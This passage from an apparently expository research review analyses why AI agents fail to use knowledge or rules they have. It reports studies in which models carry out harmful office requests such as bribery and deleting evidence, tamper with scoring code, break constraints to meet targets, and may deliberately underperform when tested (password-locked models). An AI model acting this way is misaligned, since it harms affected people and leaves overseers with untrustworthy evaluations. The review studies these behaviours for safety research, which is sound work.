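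These figures include runs that ended without an answer. Excluding those runs lowers the share of retrieval gaps from 56.9% to 39.0% for Tongyi DeepResearch and from 48.0% to 24.4% for Kimi. Many of Tongyi's unfinished runs had found a suitable document before they ran out of room in the prompt.

The definition of a utilization gap also counts a search as successful when it may have been incomplete. The agent may have found only some of the marked documents, or seen an extract that left out the crucial passage. Finding the documents clearly mattered, though. On the 366 questions where some agents found a marked document and others did not, those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%.

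All six agents used the same search program, so differences in what they found came from their queries. A retrieval gap means an agent lacked the facts it needed, which may be because it had a poor search policy or because it did not follow a good one.

In other tasks, agents more often overlook information they already have. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini in each of two environments. In simulated household tasks, the agent had never obtained the necessary information in 8 runs and had overlooked it in 20. In tasks with everyday apps, it had never obtained the information in 11 runs and had overlooked it in 10. For example, an agent asked to remove a payment card from every app removed it from one and never checked the others.

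Jiang and colleagues then added a second agent that checked every action before it took effect. This agent could look up missing facts or point out evidence the first agent had overlooked. Success on the harder app tasks rose from 42.0% to 62.6%. Since the second agent did both jobs, this improvement doesn't show whether missing facts or overlooked evidence had caused more failures.

### Lessons spoiled by rewriting

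An agent that follows its lessons will do badly if the lessons are wrong. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that repeatedly rewriting lessons can make them faulty, even when the lessons come from correct solutions. The study used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids.

GPT-5.4 first solved 19 of these puzzles without a memory. It then received the correct solutions one at a time and updated its written lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of them. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

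A larger repeat of the experiment suggests a smaller effect. Over ten runs on 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5% without a memory, 55.1% after one round of memory updates and 38.5% after ten. The researchers had chosen puzzles that the model could solve without a memory, so the 58.5% may be too high. The fall between the first and tenth rounds doesn't depend on that figure.

The bad lessons had led the model away from methods it already had. Its weights had not changed, so it could presumably still solve the puzzles if the experimenters removed the memory. In a simulated online shop, deleting one faulty lesson raised the success rate, because that lesson had kept the agent clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now". The harm from these lessons shows that agents do sometimes apply what they store.

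Lessons got worse when the model combined experiences from different kinds of task or dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. For example, advice about putting an object away misled an agent that had to clean the object first. Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its memory, to find out which part of the updating did the harm.

| How the memory was updated | Accuracy |
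|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons only, with old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add or delete lessons, but don't edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons only, with old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep raw records, with no lessons | 76.6% |

Banning rewriting gained only 6.8 points when the old lessons stayed visible, and hiding them as well gained another 20. Much of the harm therefore seems to have come from old lessons influencing new ones, although the paper calls rewriting the most damaging single step.

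More capable models also declined after early gains. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without a memory. When given full control of its memory, it peaked at 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40% without a memory to a peak of 58%, then fell to 48%, still above its starting score. Some of the fall from each peak may be chance, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly luck.

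### Sticking with one way of training a model

Agents that train other models have to decide when their approach has stopped working. In *PostTrainBench*, an agent gets ten hours and one powerful chip to improve a small language model. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,338 of these attempts in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*. They classified a switch of training algorithm, data source or sequence of training stages as a change of strategy, and anything smaller, such as fixing a bug or adjusting a setting, as a change in execution.

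Agents changed strategy between consecutive training runs in only 74 of 3,557 cases, or 2.1%. Their first choice depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by training all of the small model's weights on example answers, while Codex CLI usually chose a method that trains only a small number of weights.

The researchers divide an agent's shortfall into two parts:

total gap = (best possible score − best score with the first strategy) + (best score with the first strategy − actual score)

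Suppose the best possible score is 80, the best score with the agent's first strategy is 60, and the agent scores 50. The agent loses 20 points because of its strategy and 10 because of how it carries that strategy out. The 20-point loss could be due to either a knowledge failure or a use failure.

To see which it was, Lim and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that reviewed its results. The extra help improved its scores considerably, but Claude adopted all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. In one task, the reviewer repeatedly recommended reinforcement learning, and the journal recorded that the current method had stopped producing gains. Claude wrote a reinforcement learning program but never ran it.

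The agent therefore knew about the alternative and could carry it out when a person told it to. The researchers ran one comparison for each of three tasks, in which they copied an unfinished attempt and instructed the agent to switch. It did better than the original attempt every time, by up to 17.44 points. When they only asked it to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it always kept its existing strategy.

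This is fairly strong evidence of a use failure, though the agent may not have known that switching would help. It had limited time, and a new method could have failed. The researchers also chose when to switch and to what, so the comparisons show that a better option existed but not that the agent could have identified it. The 2.1% figure doesn't measure how often switching would have been right. The controlled tests used Opus 4.6 because newer models, including Claude Fable 5, had given erratic results or been trained on the test questions.

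### What would show that an agent cannot learn?

An agent that still makes the same mistake after 100 tasks has failed to learn from them, but it may be capable of learning. GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% when it used lessons it kept rewriting and 76.6% when it used raw records of the same experience. Someone who tested only the rewritten lessons might have concluded that the model couldn't learn from experience, when the main problem was how its memory worked.

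An experimenter can find which step fails by replacing one step at a time. A person writes a correct lesson and adds it to the agent's memory. If performance improves, the agent's own lessons were probably missing or wrong. If it doesn't, the experimenter puts the lesson directly into the prompt, so the agent doesn't have to retrieve it. If the agent still fails, reminding it of the lesson when it has to decide can test whether it was overlooking the lesson.

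Some failures may remain even then. An agent that can't work out where a Four in a Row piece will land probably needs a tool or further training rather than better advice. The claim that an agent cannot learn continually is much stronger if the agent still fails after all these kinds of help, including weight updates.

An agent may improve just because its prompt is longer, or because it has stored the answers to questions that come up again. Testing it on new tasks, both with its real memory and with an irrelevant one of the same length, would show whether it had learned anything useful.

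### Safety tests of agents that change

A safety test describes an agent as it was when tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains why this matters if a model's weights keep changing. Its hypothetical example is a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when tested. After release, some users object to its refusals, many of them for legitimate reasons. The assistant learns that giving in usually satisfies people, so it gradually refuses less. The original test result no longer describes the assistant, although nobody attacked it or meant to make it less safe.

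This example is hypothetical, and the article excludes agents that only store text, partly because a harmful document is easier to delete than a habit in the weights. But the memory experiments show that stored text can change an agent's behaviour substantially while its weights stay the same. A test with an empty memory may therefore be a poor guide to how the same agent behaves after six months of use. If an agent has stored the lesson "delete old files after the customer approves", rewriting it could remove the approval condition.

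An agent may fail a test of dangerous abilities because it doesn't use something it knows. It could then become more dangerous, without learning any new facts, if a later lesson or instruction prompts it to use that knowledge. Testers can reduce this risk by also testing the agent with good strategies and strong prompts.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests logging what a system learns and retesting the system when it has changed by more than a set amount. For agents with memories, developers could save regular copies of the memory, repeat the safety tests with each copy, and restore an earlier one if the results get worse. Monitoring only the memory's text would not be enough, because agents ignore some lessons and follow others too closely.

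## Rules that models can state and then break

An agent may store the rule "delete old files after the customer approves" in its memory and still delete files that nobody approved. It may have lost the approval condition when it rewrote its notes. It may know the whole rule but mistake the customer's "looks good", written about something else, for approval. It may be able to say, if asked, that approval is missing, but still follow the latest message, which tells it to free up space. Or it may have a conflicting aim, such as a high score for the amount of space it frees, which waiting for approval would lower.

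Losing the condition is a knowledge failure. Misreading the customer's message is a mistake about the situation, like the budget agent's out-of-date ledger. An agent that follows the latest message or chases the score has a use failure either way, because it had the rule and didn't choose it. (An agent that means to follow the rule and types the wrong folder name has made an execution failure.)

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Remedy |
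|---|---|---|
| The model did not know the rule | It can't state the rule in a fresh conversation, but complies once told it | Teach the rule |
| It did not see that the rule applied | It states the rule but misjudges this case, and complies once told the missing fact | Better information, or practice on unclear cases |
| It knew, but something else decided | It judges the case correctly when asked, and a reminder just before it acts is enough | A compulsory check before acting, or training that rewards acting on the rule |
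| It pursued a conflicting aim | It breaks the rule more often when doing so pays, even after a reminder | Change what training rewards, or block the action from outside |

A reminder that works may also have taught the model something, as the plan in the budget task may have. To find out whether a conflicting aim is involved, an experimenter can vary what the model stands to gain. If the agent deletes unapproved files just as often when nobody scores it on free space, the score wasn't the reason. Some cases will be unclear, since a trained tendency to please the user could count as a habit or an aim. An aim is the better description if the agent finds another way to the same result when the experimenter blocks the first.

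### Objecting to a request and carrying it out

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on requests that were clearly wrong but sounded like ordinary office work. One told the model to delete all emails about a project before a court could ask for them. The models had 21 general-purpose tools, none harmful in itself, for jobs such as deleting files or filtering job applicants. The researchers wrote 108 requests and tested each in five languages, with and without various kinds of social pressure, and under two system prompts (the standing instructions that come before the user's message).

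In 16,822 of about 194,000 trials, the model made a tool call that could change something and filled in real details. OpenAI's o4-mini classified the model as carrying out the harmful request without objecting in 86.19% of these cases, and as carrying it out but also refusing or raising an ethical objection in 8.57%. In most of the rest, the model's action was defensive, such as reporting the request to the compliance department.

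In one case, a user told Qwen3-14B to bribe an environmental inspector and record the payment as consulting. The model called the payment tool and changed the description of the transaction. It then confirmed that it had done so, warned that bribery is illegal, and recommended legal alternatives.

The judge read the model's final text, written after its tool calls, so an objection like this shows that the model had the rule available but not that it was considering the rule when it acted. Qwen3-14B may have recognised the problem only when it described what it had done. If models had to say whether a request was acceptable before using a tool, the experimenters could tell whether a model had recognised the problem late or disregarded it.

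Under the neutral system prompt, models took harmful action in 13.64% of trials. The rate fell to 2.76% under a second prompt, which instructed them to evaluate each request and refuse anything unethical, illegal or harmful. This prompt didn't specify which requests were harmful, so the models must have been able to recognise most of them. But some of the improvement may have come from new information, because the models also learned from the prompt that the operator wanted them to refuse.

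Whether a model recognizes that a request breaks a rule can depend heavily on wording. With the ethical prompt, Llama 3.1 8B took harmful action in 1.23% of trials in English and 40.22% in Hindi. It evidently had the rule, and the most likely explanation is that it often failed to recognize that a request in Hindi broke it. However, another model translated the requests, and no bilingual person checked the translations systematically.

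The effects of social pressure are harder to interpret. Under the neutral prompt, a claim of prior approval (for example, that the legal department had found no problem) raised the rate of harmful action from 12.27% to 15.10%. Such a claim gives the model a reason to think the rule doesn't apply. Invoking a superior, such as a vice-president who wanted the job done urgently, raised the rate almost as much, to 14.76%, even though it gives the model no such reason.

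### Differences between models and doubts about the judge

The models differed greatly in how often they objected to what they were doing. The next table gives the objection rate as a share of trials with a substantive tool call, and the harmful action rate as a share of all trials.

| Model | Trials with a substantive call | Acted and objected | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 272 | 50.4% | 3.6% |
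| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,603 | 37.6% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,246 | 9.0% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3,036 | 4.1% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 | 0 | – | 0% |

Llama 3.1 8B produced about 600 of the 1,441 cases, so the overall figure of 8.57% depends heavily on which models the researchers included. Qwen3-14B rarely objected but took harmful action in nearly half of its trials, so a low objection rate isn't a good sign.

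A model that causes no harm in a test has not necessarily chosen to avoid it. When Bonás and colleagues gave the models legitimate tasks with the same tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 61. Gemini could clearly use the tools and declined to misuse them, but some of Haiku's harmless outcomes may reflect a general reluctance or difficulty in using tools.

The judge's labels are also uncertain. One of the researchers, a native speaker of Portuguese, labelled 83 Portuguese cases without knowing which model had produced them. The judge had put 21 of these in the "acted and objected" category, and the researcher agreed on 14 of them. Of the other seven, three were plain compliance, three were ambiguous, and one was a defensive use of the tool.

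This doesn't mean the true rate must be lower. The researcher also found objections in 2 of the 24 cases that the judge had called plain compliance, a category that makes up 86.19% of the total. If the judge makes the same errors everywhere, the corrected rate is:

(14/21 × 8.57%) + (2/24 × 86.19%) = 5.7% + 7.2% = 12.9%

More than half of this estimate comes from two cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.9% to 24.1%. On the same 607 responses, o4-mini gave a rate of 8.7%, and two other judge models gave 8.2% and 6.9%. The phenomenon is therefore real, but its frequency is uncertain, especially in Mandarin, where the judge found the highest rate (16.1%) and nobody checked the labels by hand.

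### Answering in a weak subject

A rule can also concern the model's own limits, such as "get help with anything you are likely to get wrong". *MIRROR* tested this by first measuring the accuracy of 16 models in eight subjects, including arithmetic, spatial questions and social questions. It counted a subject as weak for a model if accuracy there was below that model's own median. The models then worked on tasks that each combined two subjects. A model failed if it went ahead without help in a weak subject and got the answer wrong.

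| Help given | Failures in weak subjects |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| The model sees its own scores | 60.5% |
| It also gets an instruction to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside program decides who handles the task | 14.3% |

(The paper's discussion gives the rate without help as 56.2%, which doesn't match its main results.)

The paper concludes that the models' problem is control, not self-knowledge. But a model's scores describe only its situation. The instruction supplied a policy for dealing with that situation, and failures fell by 9 points. The 51.4% that remained is stronger evidence that the models fail to carry out a policy they have been given, because by then they had both the scores and the instruction.

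Some of those attempts may have been reasonable. Weakness is relative to each model's own median, so even an excellent model would have weak subjects. A model with a fair chance of being right may do better to try. The failure rate also leaves out models that ignored their scores and happened to answer correctly.

The outside program's advantage is partly a matter of definition, because a task it sends elsewhere can't count as a failure, whatever happens next. Of the tasks it sent away, 38.7% were ones the model would not have failed. Under the paper's assumption that the helper receiving these tasks was right about half the time, as in one of its tests, overall success rose from 37.3% to 47.5%, which is useful but much less dramatic than a 76% cut in failures. The program also doesn't help show whether the model lacked a good policy or failed to carry it out, because it takes the decision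 away from the model.

### Cheating that models later condemn

In 2025, the evaluator METR reported that frontier models sometimes cheated on its programming tasks, for example by tampering with the code that scored their work. In one test, METR asked OpenAI's o3 ten times whether this kind of solution was what the user had intended, and it answered no each time.

Newer models show the same pattern in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which pressures agents to meet performance targets. After each serious violation, the researchers asked the same model, in a separate conversation, to judge what the agent had done. Grok 4.20 called 46 of its 49 violations unethical, and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview called 22 of its 23 unethical. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations. Of the 11 models that had violations, seven called at least 82% of their own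 violations unethical.

These answers suggest that the models probably knew the rules. But judging a finished record is easier than acting in the middle of a task, because the harm is already visible and there is nothing else to attend to. The percentages would also be weaker evidence if the models called many acceptable runs unethical too, much as the Vienna students tended to call every strategy helpful. Asking a model about a planned action before it acts would better test what it knew at the time.

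It is harder to tell whether the models had a conflicting aim. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classes three behaviours as goal misalignment: breaking a constraint to meet a target, carrying out a harmful request to satisfy the user, and finding unintended ways to get a high score. In all three, the agent fulfils the stated objective but violates a limit that the objective does not state.

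The model could have cheated because it was trying to get a high score. It could equally have been repeating methods that training rewarded for making tests pass, whether or not they raise its score now. Running the same task with no score or target would help to distinguish these explanations. If the model stopped cheating, it had probably been doing so for the score.

Cheating can also start with a knowledge failure. A model that doesn't know an honest way to make a program fast enough may either accept a failing score or fake a passing one. Breaking the rule against cheating is a use failure, but the model might have followed the rule if it had known how to do the task. Teaching it the task, or giving it credit for admitting that it couldn't finish, could help in such cases.

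### Putting one agent in charge of safety

Models may also behave worse in a team than alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500.

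No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis, and treating 27 of these and nobody else would already cost $1,445 per patient on average. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed, not whether they obeyed a rule they could have followed in full.

A team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the programmers couldn't message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

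The researchers then told the manager to make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and free to change any file. They estimate that this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team across the five models, about as much as using a single agent did (24 points). It worked unevenly on two of the models. Adding a written safety specification made it more reliable, and the two measures together raised the share by 32 points.

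The safety lead probably added no new knowledge of sepsis or programming, since a single copy of the same model, given only the ordinary task, did about as well as a team with a lead. In another condition, every programmer was told that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw, but this didn't reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else.

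The lead did learn something about its role, though. An ordinary programmer had instructions to build one part, and the researchers point out that staying within such limits can be sensible. An agent that leaves someone else's unsafe code alone may know that patients will suffer but think, perhaps correctly, that it has no authority to intervene. It may therefore not see that the safety rule applies to it.

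Appointing a lead also made teams more likely to discover new facts. Teams with a lead ran the complete program on real data more often than ordinary teams, so they more often found out how many patients it missed. To see how much this mattered, the researchers adjusted the estimated benefit of having a lead for what had happened in each run.

| Adjusted for | Estimated benefit of a safety lead |
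|---|---|
| Nothing further | 26.4 points |
| Whether anyone tested the complete program | 19.7 |
| And whether anyone discovered harm | 18.2 |
| And whether anyone tried to fix it | 6.4 |

Discovering the harm seems to account for some of the benefit, and acting on that discovery seems to account for more. This is only suggestive, because a regression like this can't prove causation. The labels also came from another Claude model, which was given each run's final result before it looked for evidence of these behaviours, though it was instructed not to reason backwards from that result.

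The written specification seems to have worked differently. On its own, it raised the share of cases caught by 15 points but hardly changed how often teams tested the program or found harm. Srinivasan and colleagues think it made the programmers more cautious within their own parts.

In a second task, teams built a program that recommends news articles, where the popular articles were mostly misinformation. Appointing a safety lead helped less consistently on this task, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest here, at 3 points. A team's behaviour on one task therefore poorly predicts its behaviour on another.

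### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Running the same task many times gives another kind of evidence, which doesn't depend on what a model says about its behaviour. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between runs. *Error-incoherence* is the researchers' term for the share of the error that comes from variance.

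Suppose a model follows a rule in 90 of 100 runs, and we score each run 1 if it complies and 0 if it doesn't. Its average score is 0.9, so the squared bias is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is 90% of the total error of 0.10.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, with at least 30 runs per question. Error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take more reasoning, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and, if anything, less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though the trend on the hardest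 questions was noisy.

The paper links bias to misalignment, meaning the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and compares failures from variance to industrial accidents. But bias can come from causes other than a wrong aim, and variance from causes other than failed execution. The budget agent that never learned about the reserve removes the projector every time, so its error is all bias, but the cause is ignorance. Ignorance also produces variance when a model doesn't know an answer and guesses. Execution failures can be consistent too, if a model always makes a mistake at the same step.

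*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post, makes a similar objection to one of the paper's experiments. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The smaller networks had more bias, but the post argues that this was only because they weren't good enough at the task, and that they had no other objective.

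Another objection in the post is that error-incoherence is a proportion, so it can be high even when the errors are tiny. A very capable model with almost no bias and slightly more variance would count as highly incoherent, and a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. In a reply, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment.

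For a simple rule, the measure has a further limitation. If a model complies with probability p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), which add up to 1 − p. Error-incoherence is then:

p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

This is just the rate at which the model complies. Any model that breaks a rule in one run out of ten has an error-incoherence of 90%, whether it slipped, forgot the rule or cheated. (Hägele and colleagues use a squared measure of this kind for programming, where each test passes or fails, and one based on probabilities for multiple-choice questions.)

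The result also depends on which runs the experimenter groups together. Suppose a model always breaks a rule in the 10 situations where it gains by doing so, and never in 90 others. Its errors are perfectly consistent if we analyse each situation separately, but if we treat all 100 as repetitions of one task, 90% of its error looks like variance, which hides the conflicting aim. An experimenter who suspects such an aim should therefore sort the runs by what the model stood to gain.

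A model might also deliberately underperform when it believes it is being tested. Neither its average score nor the spread of its scores would then reliably show what it can do.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far a model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what its developers intended. If developers reward a model for passing tests when they want working software, a model that cheats may be meeting its training objective very well. The researchers expect errors of this second kind to dominate in capable models with badly specified training objectives.

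The split is more useful for choosing a remedy. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging can therefore reduce inconsistent errors even when their cause is unknown, but it won't correct an agent that breaks the rule every time. An agent also can't average over actions it has already taken, so to protect the customer's files it would have to compare several independent decisions before deleting anything.

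## What each test shows and what it can miss

Comparing several independent decisions might save the customer's files, but it wouldn't show why an agent would have deleted them. The next table lists nine tests that can help find the cause of such a failure.

| Test | What a positive result suggests | What it assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the policy | The model can state it | A model that states a policy can also follow it | The model recites a rule it can't apply |
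| Tell the model to use its own policy | It had the policy but wasn't choosing it | The prompt gives no hint about the policy | The prompt helps in some other way |
| Supply the correct policy | Its own policy was missing or wrong | The model needed more than a reminder | A reminder passes for a lesson |
| Remove the alternatives | It could take the remaining option all along | The removal doesn't give the answer away | The model takes the only option left |
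| Let code carry out the policy | Errors in execution caused the failures | The code makes no decisions of its own | The code supplies part of the policy |
| Compare with a fair reference policy | A better choice was possible on the same information | The reference knows nothing extra | Missing information looks like bad judgement |
| Probe the activations | They contain the fact | The model uses the fact | The probe works out the fact itself |
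| Alter stored lessons | The model's actions depend on them | Nothing else about the prompt changed | The altered text distracts the model |
| Train lightly | The policy was within reach | The data were too few to teach it | A few examples teach a simple rule |

Several of these false results have occurred in real experiments. A prompt that encouraged arithmetic shortcuts also helped GPT-4.1-mini on problems without a shortcut. In the inventory simulation, the reference program had information about how long port congestion usually lasts that the models lacked.

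Negative results can mislead too. For example, a model may follow a rule that it can't report when asked. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested grammar in 101 languages with pairs of sentences that differ in the form of one word. One test checked whether a model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, and another asked it which sentence was grammatical. The largest instruction-following models from six families averaged 78.3% on the first test and 69.6% on the second, where guessing would get 50%. In languages with very little text online, the models averaged only 62.5% even on the first test. Because they knew little of the grammar in those languages, a small gap between the two tests there doesn't mean that they report their knowledge well.

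*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as having a capability if the model shows it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability. If the task is to translate French words, a reasonable prompt can tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. It is hard to show through prompting that a model lacks a capability, because nobody can try every reasonable prompt.

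### Why the order of the aids matters

Experimenters often add aids one at a time and credit each with the gain that follows. This can give opposite diagnoses of the same agent. In an invented example, an agent attempts 100 tasks under four conditions. One of the aids, the executor, is a program that carries out whatever policy the agent chooses.

| | Agent carries out the policy | Executor carries out the policy |
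|---|---|---|
| Agent's own policy | 20 solved | 25 solved |
| Correct policy supplied | 30 solved | 90 solved |

One experimenter supplies the policy first and sees a gain of 10, then adds the executor and sees a further gain of 60. This experimenter concludes that the agent mainly had trouble with execution. Another experimenter adds the executor first and sees a gain of 5, then supplies the policy and sees a further gain of 65, and concludes that the agent mainly lacked knowledge.

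An agent gains little from being given the correct policy if it makes mistakes in following it, or from perfect execution if its policy is bad. If neither aid ever makes the agent fail a task it could already solve, at least 55 of the 100 tasks need both.

Averaging the two orders gives the policy (10 + 65) / 2 = 37.5 points and the executor (5 + 60) / 2 = 32.5. Game theorists call these averages Shapley values. They add up to the whole gain of 70, but neither is the gain from a single remedy. If a developer taught the agent the policy and changed nothing else, it would gain 10 tasks, not 37.5.

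Aids can also overlap. Suppose a reminder and a worked example would each raise the score from 20 to 80 alone, and both together would raise it to 85. Whichever is added first gets credit for 60 points and the other for 5. An experimenter who began with the worked example might conclude that the agent needed teaching, although a reminder would have worked just as well.

Testing every combination and publishing all the scores is therefore safer. But each added aid doubles the number of conditions, so two aids require four and four aids require 16. Measuring the smaller effects also takes many tasks. If each score in the first example came from a different set of 100 tasks, the 10-point gain from the policy alone would have a standard error of about 6 points and could easily be chance. Using the same tasks in every condition usually reduces this noise.

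### When a little training shows that the policy was there

Training can test for a hidden policy without having to find the right prompt. If training on a handful of examples restores a model's performance, the model seems to have had the skill already, because so few examples are unlikely to have taught it.

Greenblatt and colleagues tried this on skills they had hidden themselves. They trained models to do well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to restore the skills without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer carries little information. Demonstrations from a weaker model restored only part of the performance, however many the researchers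 used, so an evaluator with poor demonstrations could wrongly conclude that the skill was missing.

Training on one group of problems also restored performance on other groups. This is stronger evidence than a gain on similar problems, because the model is unlikely to have learned skills that the training examples didn't show.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model takes in from its training examples:

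EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓ₁ is the model's loss on the first example just before training on it, ℓ₂ is its loss on the second, and so on. The loss measures, in bits, how unexpected the right answer was. L is the trained model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose two models start with a loss of 4 bits and finish at 0.5 bits after 100 examples. One drops to 0.5 after a single example, so its EDL is (4 + 99 × 0.5) − 100 × 0.5 = 3.5 bits. The other improves steadily and averages 2.25 bits per example, so its EDL is 225 − 50 = 175 bits. The models have the same scores before and after training, but the second needed 50 times as much information.

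*Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters achieved up to half of the gain from training all of them, and training thousands to tens of thousands achieved 95% of it.

However, a simple rule takes little information to teach. Donoway and colleagues point out that one example can settle which of many possible rules applies. "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4" or for "a simple addition problem", and one sample answer shows which is wanted. Similarly, an agent that could already add and compare but didn't know that the company's emergency reserve counts could learn this from a single worked budget. Fast improvement is good evidence of an existing policy only when the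 policy is too complicated for the examples to convey.

Early gains may also come from learning to format the answer. To avoid counting these, Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

Teaching tends to take longer, especially if a skill has many separate parts. In Donoway and colleagues' simplified model, each example shows one part at random, and the learner does well only after seeing every part. With 50 parts, the learner needs about 225 examples on average, and progress speeds up as the examples come close to covering all the parts.

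It is easier to tell that training taught a model something when the facts are arbitrary. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) trained a model to match medical terms with their identification codes. The model had stopped improving by the tenth pass through the data on codes it had shown some knowledge of beforehand, but it was still learning other codes at the twentieth. Nobody can work out such a code from the term, so if the model had no trace of it before, the training must have taught it.

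Fast learning alone does not prove that a model already had the policy. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compared copies of a small model whose answers had previously controlled the outcomes with matched copies whose answers had not. The copies with earlier control learned a test task faster, even when the correct sequence had never earned a reward before. On two of the four target sequences, they started behind the matched copies but were ahead after four training updates. After 16 updates, both groups did equally well. The earlier experience seems to have made these copies learn faster without teaching them the answers.

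A check that takes less compute is to sample the model many times before training it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) uses the term *accessible support* for everything a model can produce with a practical amount of effort. If a model uses the right method in 1% of attempts, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of revealing it, but 200 attempts have an 87% chance.

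Reinforcement learning can make such a rare method common. In a standard version that penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, the ideal result is:

new odds = old odds × e^(reward advantage / β)

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. With old odds of 1 to 99, a reward advantage of 1 and β = 0.2, the new odds are about 3 to 2. The model now uses the method about 60% of the time, though it could already produce it. It is partly a matter of definition whether a model has a policy if the method appears once in 100 attempts. The experimenter also has to read the working, because guesses would get many multiple-choice questions right.

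### Are describing and following a policy separate skills?

A model that can explain a procedure perfectly but can't perform it may know the procedure and fail to use it. Or explaining and performing could be unrelated skills, and the model has only the first. In that case, "knows but fails to act" misdescribes the model, because it has no knowledge that it is failing to use.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, starting from exams. A few questions can test whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will both define and write haikus wrongly. A good set of questions catches all the usual human misunderstandings, so a person who answers every question correctly almost certainly understands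 the concept.

The same inference works for a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do. If a model can misunderstand haikus in a way that no person would, it may define them correctly and still not understand them. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

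They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when they had to produce an example, and 40% of the time when they had to edit one. When they had to say whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong about 28% of the time. (The paper gives this as 0.55, on a scale where 1 is chance.)

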